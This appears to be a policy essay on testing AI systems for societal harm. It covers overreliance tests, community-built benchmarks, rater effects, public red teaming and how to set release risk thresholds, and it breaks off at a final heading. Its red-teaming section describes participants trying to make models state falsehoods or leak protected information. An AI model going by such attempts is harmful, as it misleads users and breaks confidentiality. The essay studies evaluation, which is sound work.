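The common worry that "people will rely on AI too much" is too broad to test as stated. A tester has to narrow the concern, find a behaviour that would reveal it, write test items, choose a scoring rule and set a pass mark. The table shows one way to do this.

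| Step | A possible test for overreliance |
|---|---|
| Concern | People accept a chatbot's wrong answers without checking them |
| Observable behaviour | Someone who had the right answer gives it up after reading the chatbot's wrong one |
| Test items | Forty everyday questions about things like medicine labels and rental contracts, ten of which the chatbot deliberately answers wrongly |
| Scoring rule | Of people's right first answers to those ten questions, the share they change to the chatbot's wrong answer |
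| Pass mark | At most five percentage points above the share for people who read the same wrong answers on an ordinary web page |

Suppose 500 people take the test with the chatbot and another 500 with the web page. Each group gives 5,000 first answers to the ten questions, and 4,000 of them are right. The chatbot group then gives up 1,200 right answers (30%) and the web page group 880 (22%). The gap is eight points, so the chatbot fails with a pass mark of five points but would have passed with one of ten. No experiment can show which pass mark is correct, because the choice is about how much dependence people will accept in return for a useful tool, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

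If a test counts only how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, a chatbot that nobody believes will get a perfect score. A sensible tester would also count how often people reject its right answers.

A developer could run a cheaper test, without human participants, that checks whether the chatbot admits uncertainty and points to other sources. Software can score thousands of such answers overnight. But this test wouldn't show whether people rely on the chatbot too much, because they may not read its warnings. Some forms of overreliance also develop slowly. To find out whether people lose a skill, researchers would have to follow them for months, so a developer would need to start the study long before launch.

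### What Americans wanted tested in 2023

Over two weeks in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI's participation, asked 1,000 Americans to rank concerns about AI, and they ranked overreliance highest (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and region.

The organisers wanted to learn which harms the public would like measured. They chose testing partly because tests are specific enough to act on, and partly because a developer can test for more than one harm, such as manipulation and bias, so participants did not have to agree on a single priority. In a talk that OpenAI published as *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), the project's founders compared such tests to air quality sensors. They also said it was difficult to decide whom to ask, because users alone might be "the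 most enthusiastic people in the room" and it was hard to know who would be worst affected by such a new technology.

Participants used All Our Ideas, an online tool where users see two statements at a time and choose the one that matters more. They could also add their own statements. The tool turns each statement's wins and losses into a priority score, where about 50 means it won as often as it lost. The scores are relative, so a statement that almost everyone agrees with can still score low if people care more about the others.

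The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements that remained after moderation, and participants wrote the other 44, including the five that scored highest. This is a good argument for letting people write their own statements. But the moderators removed statements that the organisers could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", so people who opposed releasing these systems altogether had no way to register that view.

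The winning statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation was second with 66. A proposal to regulate AI like nuclear weapons scored only 35, and a proposal to drop the rules and let AI "run wild" scored lowest, with 20.

Overreliance may not be the public's main worry, although the statement that mentions it ranked first. That statement combines two ideas, and people may have voted for it because they wanted to understand AI. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, "Understanding" ranked second and "Cognitive Impact", which included overreliance tests, ranked twelfth. However, "Cognitive Impact" contained only three statements, so its average is not very reliable.

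When the organisers asked the public what to measure, much of the response was about who should be in charge. Oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific risk. The organisers acknowledged that many of the public's main concerns were therefore outside the scope of tests.

Six participants then discussed their concerns with OpenAI. The organisers had picked them from the first volunteers to respond, so they were not a representative group, but they could give details that a ranking leaves out. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and said she was becoming dependent herself. The organisers used these conversations to define overreliance as people engaging less in decisions, accepting a chatbot's output uncritically, and neglecting other sources.

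The report recommended testing how often users believe misinformation from a chatbot compared with the same misinformation from a person. It also recommended long-term studies of skills. These recommendations translated the public's concern into behaviour that could be observed, but the report did not provide test items, a scoring rule or a pass mark.

OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the findings and respond. In its published reply, it agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" but did not commit to a particular test or date. It also pointed out that it had already discussed the risk in its GPT-4 documentation.

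In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, to its standard safety tests for new models. It presented the change as part of its work with mental health clinicians. The 2023 participants had given a statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots a score of only 37, among the five lowest, so it is hard to credit their ranking for the new test.

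The low score also shows that a public ranking can quickly go out of date. By 2025, 13.7% of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's international surveys said someone they knew had had deeply concerning or reality-distorting interactions with AI (*Democracy and AI*, 2025). A developer that still chose its tests from the 2023 list would probably have neglected this problem.

### Tests written by communities

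The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from asking people what to test to helping them write the tests. Its free platform, Weval, lets doctors, teachers and civil society groups create tests without technical training. According to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, each test comes with prompts, scoring criteria and a procedure for checking that it works.

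About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to produce 400 prompts and 107 scoring criteria for a test of political bias. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. Public input suits this test especially well because no expert could write a definition of bias that all sides would trust. In October 2026 the Project published lessons from a similar test of free expression, built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

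Other Weval tests use local knowledge or experience of harm. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the project and local groups asked chatbots practical civic questions. Most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included the local context. For a test on suicide risk, child safety and psychotic symptoms, the project worked with mental health professionals and the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots.

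Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, describes using public views from over 70 countries as "ground truth" for such tests. That makes sense for a question like what people regard as biased, but it would be a mistake for one like the correct dose of a drug, which most people can get wrong.

Samiksha, an Indian programme, has the best-documented method. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, which tested health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam between June and August 2025. Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the pilot with Karya, an organisation that pays people across India to produce and check data.

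The researchers interviewed five civil society organisations, most of which already ran chatbots, and grouped the concerns they heard into eight health topics. Fifteen of Karya's workers, five for each language, then wrote questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. One asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, and another asked if it was true that women who often wear jeans are less likely to have children. The workers wrote 810 questions from scratch and adapted others from the logs of a working chatbot.

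The researchers also condensed the organisations' advice into four scoring criteria: clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and the balance between completeness and brevity. Raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each and recorded a spoken explanation.

The organisations stressed that people rarely describe their whole situation at first, so a chatbot should ask questions before it advises, but none of the four criteria specifically rewards asking questions. The test also allowed only one answer to each question, so a model that asked for more information might have looked unhelpful. The project returned to this kind of problem in an April 2026 post, *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*.

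The researchers' examples affected the questions too. After an example about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. The workers were between 19 and 36 years old, and all but one had a university education, although the topics included elderly care. Several of the organisations warned the researchers that they couldn't speak for users. Hamna and colleagues plan to recruit more widely, pay the organisations, and replace the topic examples with more general ones.

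The programme has grown since the pilot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives totals of more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations. It also describes a further stage, in which domain experts check a sample of the community's ratings.

The same post shows what such a test can catch. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want him jailed. The chatbot replies in English, cites the correct law and tells her to apply to an official or a magistrate. That reply might get full marks on a legal test. A reply based on a helpline counsellor's experience would offer her a confidential number to call, in her own language. One based on advice from legal groups would explain that getting a protection order is different from sending her husband to prison.

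Developers have shown some interest. When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office, it announced that it was building tests for agriculture and law with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. It said the work would inform how it improves future models and that it intended to publish the tests. It did not promise in the announcement to hold back a model that does badly on them.

The Collective Intelligence Project makes the larger claim that its tests influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025. It does not name a model or describe what changed, though it may know things that outsiders do not.

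Tests about local life can fill real gaps, but researchers and experts can write them without asking the people who will use the systems. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) presents six tests for India, including one on social bias, and argues that no one can claim to measure bias there with a test that omits caste. Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* describes more than 8,000 questions in seven African languages, written with 155 experts.

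The growing number of tests also lets developers choose which results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that India's main developers have not settled on a common test for Indian languages and that most published results come from the developers themselves. A company can therefore publish good results and leave out a community's test on which its model did badly.

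### How the choice of raters changes a score

In the Samiksha pilot, 23 people and two AI models scored answers from three chatbots. The AI judges gave nearly all the answers high marks, while the human raters gave lower and more varied ones. Hamna and colleagues found that people penalised missing information, subtle factual errors and awkward language that the AI judges tended to overlook.

The researchers measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The two AI judges had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human raters. The low agreement may be partly because scores were bunched near the maximum, which left little variation to compare. Even so, a developer that used only AI judges would have seen much more favorable results.

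The choice of judge also affected which chatbot won. In paired comparisons, people gave first place to Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it to Sarvam-M, from India. Sarvam-M, the other AI judge, rated Qwen3's answers above its own. All three judges put Meta's Llama last. AI judges may therefore be able to identify the weakest model but not to choose between the best two.

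Human raters also disagree with each other. One of the organisations told the researchers that community health workers like short answers, while patients and carers like longer, more reassuring ones. Suppose a chatbot's long answers satisfy 80% of patients and 40% of health workers. A panel with four patients for every health worker would give it a score of 72%, and a panel with the opposite mix would give it 48%. If the pass mark were 60%, the chatbot would pass with the first panel and fail with the second, so whoever recruited the panel would decide the result.

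Testers can avoid this by publishing a separate score for each group or requiring a pass in every group. Requiring a pass in every group protects small groups, much as the cross-group score does in a collective dialogue, but each added group makes the test harder to pass. People who run public leaderboards where users vote on answers have less control over the mix of voters, because users decide for themselves whether to vote.

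Where raters live can matter too. Hamna and colleagues cite earlier research in which people from outside a region were more likely than locals to accept stereotyped depictions of the region as representative. Recruiting more raters from the wrong place would make the results more consistent without correcting this error.

Better recruitment will not settle disagreements about values. One of the Indian organisations saw a use for reassuring answers that might be slightly misleading, provided the chatbot also sent the person to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete, accurate answers with references. A scoring rule has to favour one of these, and the people who choose between them should be open about their choice.

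### Societal testing by governments

Government institutes can choose what to test AI systems for, rather than leaving that choice to developers. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) reports that the project's staff founded two teams there, one on societal impacts and one on AI and democracy, and co-led work on whether AI systems should behave like people.

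The project and the institute also studied what people learn about politics from chatbots. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. The 2023 report on overreliance had recommended comparing chatbots with other sources in this way. The result addresses only part of the concern about overreliance, because people can learn just as much from a chatbot and still become too dependent on it.

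The institute's staff work for an elected government, but they choose the questions themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that the British and American institutes used findings from its international surveys to help decide what to evaluate. This gives the public some indirect influence.

The US government has mostly tested unreleased models for national security risks. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in 2026 that leading American developers had agreed to submit models before release for tests focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests for overreliance or caste bias would fall outside those areas.

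### Public red teaming

The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a computer security conference in Las Vegas, with White House support. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta supplied models, whose names the organisers hid from participants. In timed sessions, participants tried to produce failures such as false political claims, discriminatory statements or the disclosure of information a model was supposed to protect. Graders then decided which attempts had succeeded.

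The organisers counted 2,244 participants, eight models and 17,469 conversations. Participants succeeded in causing a failure in 2,702 of the conversations, or about 15.5%. This rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet a failure, because the participants were trying to cause failures, chose among tasks of different difficulty, and had little time. It is more useful for comparing models or types of failure within the event than for judging whether a chatbot is safe.

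The companies had already launched their chatbots, so the results came too late to influence that decision. Developers could still use the findings to fix weaknesses or prepare tests for later models. But participation was voluntary and did not oblige any company to report what it had fixed.

Singapore used red teaming in 2024 to look for cultural stereotypes in AI models. Its media regulator and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 participants from nine Asian countries, many of them specialists in language or culture, and held a larger round online. Participants tested four models in English and regional languages. This approach can reveal insults that a reviewer in California would not recognise. However, people may disagree about whether an answer is a stereotype or a fair generalisation, so the graders' backgrounds matter as much as the testers'.

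The American standards agency NIST tried a broader design that year in its ARIA pilot, which combined tests of the model, red teaming, and field tests in which people used an application normally. The applications were for modest tasks, such as planning meals or discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. The field tests are the most relevant part for a problem like overreliance, because red teamers trying to catch a chatbot's mistakes are already sceptical of it, unlike the people overreliance affects.

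Smaller events have given participants more say over what to look for. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, held an event that combined red teaming with exploring how AI could be useful in Black people's lives. Such an event can lead a community to discuss what it wants from AI, even if participants find fewer faults than they would in a competition.

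### Can public testing affect a release?

One objection is that ordinary people will miss the most serious dangers. This is correct for dangers such as a chatbot giving instructions for making a dangerous virus. Someone without training cannot tell whether the instructions would work, and it would be reckless to let a crowd find out. Even with health advice, Samiksha's raters could judge only whether an answer seemed accurate. This is why the larger programme has experts check some of the ratings, and another Weval project had 20 medical professionals review its questions on reproductive and maternal health.

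Experts have blind spots too, as the reply to the woman in danger at home showed. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, a perspective in the journal PNAS, argues that people with lived experience can improve the science because AI systems adapt to several layers of social context that shape their outcomes. Conventional tests are not reliable enough to justify leaving these people out. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current methods often fail to anticipate how systems perform in the real world. It makes sense to leave testing for weapons risks to specialists and to involve the public in testing for harms that people can recognise from their own lives.

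Critics also object that findings arrive too late. This was true of DEF CON and of the Samiksha pilot, which tested models that were already available. But once a community has written a good set of questions, a developer can use it to test each later model before release, in a few hours if software does the scoring.

If a test is reused after its questions become public, the questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model's score may then improve without any improvement in its behaviour. Testers can keep some questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust them. The Indian results also showed that software is a poor substitute for human raters. Hamna and colleagues suggest using AI judges for most of the work and people for the most important or risky cases. A developer could recruit those people while it is still training the model, so that they are ready when it needs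 them.

The most damaging objection is that developers have no duty to act on what the public finds. Shakeel Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, complained in April 2026 that the leading companies still made the final decision on what to release and when. More participants or better questions would not change that. Even if a community shows that a chatbot encourages overreliance, the company can still launch it.

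According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to first establish which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. For the overreliance test, a developer could apply this advice by announcing in advance that a gap of more than five points would delay the launch. The public could then see if the developer broke that commitment, but could not stop the launch.

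Customers, especially governments, have more power. The Collective Intelligence Project wants Samiksha to inform Indian decisions about which AI systems to buy or authorise for public services. A state health department could require any clinic chatbot it buys to pass a community's test. It would need to publish the pass mark before seeing any bidder's results, so that it could not lower the standard for a favourite. A company whose chatbot failed would lose the contract but could still sell the chatbot to other customers.

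## How much risk is acceptable: setting release thresholds

A pass mark for overreliance covers a harm that people know from daily life and testers can measure. Releasing a highly capable model also carries risks that testers cannot measure directly, such as a terrorist attack that succeeds only because an AI system helped. The developer has to estimate the chance of such an attack before release and decide whether that chance is small enough.

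Most developers have not published a numerical limit on the risk they accept, if they have one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. The paper found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. All 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* score below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. When a company states no limit, its choice of safeguards sets one implicitly, which leaves outsiders little to examine.

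### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

A risk threshold might be "at most 1 chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people". Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not directly whether it meets this limit, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using the risk threshold to work out a capability threshold. The developer sets the limit, then builds a risk model that maps how a capability could lead to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

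Suppose that 200 people a year would try to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding. With help from a new model, each has a chance of 1 in a million. The model then adds this much risk:

200 × (0.000001 − 0.0000001) = 0.00018 a year

That is about one extra successful attack every 5,600 years. If safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, the rate falls to 0.000018 a year (about one every 56,000 years).

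| | Added risk per year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) | Limit of 1 in a million (0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.00018 | Fails | Fails |
| Safeguards that stop 90% | 0.000018 | Passes | Fails |

Two developers could agree on every estimate here and still make opposite decisions about release if they set different risk limits. To meet the stricter limit, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.4% of the added risk.

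The same figures give the capability threshold. With 200 attackers, a limit of 1 in 10,000 lets the model add 5 in 10 million to each attacker's chance of success, so a model without safeguards may raise that chance from 1 in 10 million to at most 6 in 10 million. The stricter limit allows an increase of only 5 in a billion, a twentieth of the attacker's original chance. In practice, a developer that adopted it would need safeguards on any model that gave attackers noticeable help.

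Nobody can observe a success rate of 6 in 10 million either, so testers would have to use a stand-in, such as how much further novices get on a harmless version of the task with the model's help. They would then have to judge what this implies about real attackers, which is one of the least reliable steps in the process.

The number of attackers, their chances of success and the effectiveness of the safeguards are questions of fact, even if the answers are little better than guesses, and members of the public have no special knowledge of them. The limit and the decision to focus on attacks that kill 1,000 people are value judgements. Standard risk management separates the two. In the stages that Ziosi and colleagues list, planning sets the criteria, analysis estimates the risk, and evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria.

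Americans seem to want public policy debates about AI to consider both science and the public's values. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they thought these debates should give 57% of their focus to science and 42% to values.

### Value judgements inside the estimate

Calculating risk also involves some value judgements, which can be easy to overlook. If a panel chose only the final limit, the developer might already have made those judgements for it.

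One is the baseline, which in the example is a world without AI. Suppose instead that the baseline includes a rival's model that already gives attackers a 9 in 10 million chance of success. The new model then adds only 1 in 10 million per attacker, or 0.00002 a year in total, and passes the looser limit without any safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and trust to use this argument.

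How a developer expresses the increase also matters. Without AI, the 200 attackers pose a total risk of 0.00002 a year. With safeguards, the model adds 0.000018, which a critic could describe as nearly doubling the risk and the developer as adding one attack every 56,000 years. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the absolute increase, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

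How much risk a limit allows also depends on what it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which kept the total about the same. A developer that applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to biological, chemical and cyber attacks would accept three times as much risk as one that applied it to their total. If ten developers each reached an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

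A risk threshold also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but could leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

Finally, someone has to decide how to treat uncertainty. If there could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 attackers, the risk that remains after safeguards is between 0.0000018 and 0.00018 a year. The model passes the looser limit on the low and middle estimates and fails it on the high one. Going by the high estimate is more cautious but might mean holding back a safe model, while going by the middle estimate might mean releasing a dangerous one. Experts can explain this choice, but they cannot tell from their expertise which mistake the public would rather risk.

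### Four ways to find the limit

For decades, regulators in other fields have had to decide how much risk is acceptable. They have mainly studied how people behave, copied other industries or weighed costs against benefits. A fourth approach is to ask people how much risk they would accept.

The first approach relies on revealed preferences, the risks people seem to accept in ordinary life, for instance by driving. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, set out the idea in a 1969 article in *Science*. He estimated that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those they don't, such as power generation. Many victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have chosen to use the model, so on Starr's reasoning the limit on AI risk should be much lower than the risk people apparently accept when they drive.

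In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people's behaviour shows which risks they accept. They asked people directly, and their participants thought the existing risks of many activities were too high. People may live with a risk because they have no affordable alternative or don't know how large it is, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they accept it.

Copying another industry is easier, and most regulators appear to have done this, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

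There is much less agreement about accidents that kill many people at once. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident with 1,000 deaths is unacceptable, and a 1 in a million chance is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, the corresponding figures are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. With safeguards, the example model's risk would fall between the two British limits but be 18,000 times the looser Swiss limit. A developer could therefore find a precedent for almost any decision it wanted to make.

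Between the two British limits, many industries apply a rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, the developer in the example could not stop at 90% without looking for better safeguards and showing why it had rejected any it did not adopt. Critics consider the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation.

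In theory, cost-benefit analysis should suit AI best because no other industry offers the same mix of benefits, but few regulators have done it systematically. Maritime regulators came close. They used company revenues to calculate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a major scientific advance. The method would also count money that goes to a developer and its customers as compensation for a danger to everyone else.

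The remaining approach, known as expressed preferences, is to ask people what risks they would accept. It can be used for a new technology with no accident record, and it lets people say that existing risks are too high. But their answers depend heavily on the question, and most people have no practice in choosing between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

### The levels of harm that companies have written down

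*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, October 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. In the quoted remark, Altman does not say how bad or how likely those things might be.

Two companies have at least put figures on severity. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), xAI, the developer of the Grok models, paid particular attention to requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. xAI kept the same figures in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August.

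xAI has since issued two newer frameworks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December of that year, includes catastrophic risk as California law defines it, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) followed in June. The figure of 100 deaths is therefore safe to quote only as xAI's position in early and mid-2025.

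OpenAI set its level much higher. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was revising the framework by August 2026, so this definition, too, is best attributed to the 2025 version.

By these definitions, a cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people would have counted as catastrophic at xAI but would not have counted as severe harm at OpenAI. There may be good reasons for the higher threshold, since a company that concentrates on the largest disasters can study them more closely. But choosing a threshold also means deciding which deaths get the most attention, and people outside the companies have as much reason to care about that as people inside them.

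Neither company's figure is a risk threshold, because neither comes with a probability. xAI's "non-trivial" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues saw the same gap in 2024, when companies that set capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was.

xAI did attach a number to its release decisions in 2025, but the number measured something else. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. The critic argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a system causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If that is right, a model could meet the criterion easily and still pose an unacceptable risk.

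### What experts told the OECD

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, helped to run the most detailed study of who should set such limits, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In September and October 2024, 166 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

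Of all 98 statements, respondents disagreed most with the one saying that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which averaged −1.43. They also disagreed with having companies set thresholds for now and governments take over later (−1.03), and leaned against governments acting alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Concern about conflicts of interest helps to explain these views. The statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey.

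Experts were less enthusiastic about the general public than about any other source of advice.

| Who should give input | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

A rating of 0.66 is still closer to "somewhat agree" than to neutral, so the experts did not reject public input. Some participants worried that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is reasonable for some thresholds, such as limits on the computing power used in training, where an ordinary citizen would have little to add. But the question covered every kind of threshold at once, and experts might have answered differently if the organisers had asked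 only about how much risk society should accept.

The experts also rated four possible bases for a risk threshold. Surveys of expert opinion averaged 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. People's revealed preferences, such as the risks they accept when they drive, came last at −0.02. The organisers did not include a statement about asking people directly, so we can't infer from this score what the experts thought of that method.

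Alongside the survey, the OECD ran an open online consultation with 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds and eight stressed public consultation. These figures are weak evidence of public opinion, because participants had to find the page, log in and answer questions about technical policy, and they included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker. Three participants had also taken part in the expert survey.

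There was no agreement on how strictly a developer should apply a risk threshold. One statement was that a developer should not treat it as an automatic bar to release, because risk estimates are too unreliable, and its average score was exactly 0. Koessler and colleagues agree with the statement. They recommend that, for now, developers rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They also warn that a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. But a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it was acceptable all along. A regulator or outside assessor could check the estimates, which would keep this benefit and weaken the incentive to produce low ones.

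### Surveys of the AI risk people would accept

A 2025 Australian survey of 933 people came closer than most to asking the public how much AI risk it would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

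Noetel, a psychologist who helped to run the survey, argues that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public will tolerate. The ratio seems to compare expected deaths per year. He likens the risk to five Dreamliner crashes a day. At about 330 people per aircraft, that would mean some 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the 150 who die on commercial flights. AI is not killing 600,000 people a year. The figure spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster evenly over time, and people may not regard that chance as equivalent to a steady number of deaths every year.

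The wish for aviation-level safety is clear, but it is hard to turn into a threshold, and two ways of doing so allow outcomes that few of the 94% can have had in mind. If the limit is 150 expected deaths a year, the developer in the earlier example could accept a 15% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is 1,500 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Noetel also gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million. If the same risk were allowed for each chatbot conversation, a company with a billion conversations a day could cause about 33 deaths a day and still meet the standard.

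The questions about trade-offs are more useful because they include a probability and what people would get in return. But support for cutting the risk to 0.5% does not show that people would accept a 0.5% risk. The answer about climate change and longer lives also depends on benefits that no developer can guarantee.

Expert estimates of the risk are just as hard to use. Noetel cites skilled forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts were much more pessimistic about the near future. They rated 24 types of AI risk over several rounds in late 2025. If business continued as usual, they thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. Even with practical safeguards, they still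 put five above 10%.

A 10% chance over five years is roughly 2% a year, or 200 times the looser limit in the example. These estimates cover AI as a whole and include purely financial disasters, so they do not show that any one model would fail. But if they are even roughly right, the overall risk is far above both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, so the choice between those limits matters less than it seems. The same experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and said developers and governments had most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks.

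### Polls on slowing down

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found large majorities of Americans in favour of caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause, and a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative. The institute campaigns on AI policy, but pollsters that don't have found similar results.

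None of these results is a threshold. A typical question on pace, from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), lets people choose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow down, or pause indefinitely. One person might choose "slow down" because she thinks the risk of disaster is 1 in 10 and would accept 1 in 100. Another might choose it because he thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 and would accept only 1 in a million. Their limits differ by a factor of 10,000. The survey also includes a question on how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. The answers are estimates of the risk, which is where the public has least to contribute, and they don't show how much risk people would accept.

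A question can also combine several issues. The 63% in the Wall Street Journal poll supported a pause in both AI development and data centre construction. Someone who feared a biological attack and someone who objected to a noisy data centre near their home could both have said yes.

Wording may also make a large difference. In a 2026 Lowy Institute poll, 64% of Australians said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), the figure was 46%, though the campaign's summary calls this "most". Only 2% of Lowy's participants chose neither side, so its question probably pushed undecided people to pick one.

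Opinions are also changing quickly. The Lowy figure had risen by 12 points since 2024. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. People have good reason to change their minds when the technology changes. But growing concern could mean that they now think AI is more dangerous, or that they are less willing to accept risk, and only the second would be a reason to tighten the limit.

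Polls are better evidence about who should make the decision, because people can answer that question without having a view on small probabilities. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Only 9% thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly designed to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies. These results are consistent with the OECD experts' rejection of thresholds set by companies alone.

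### Asking for a limit that a developer could use

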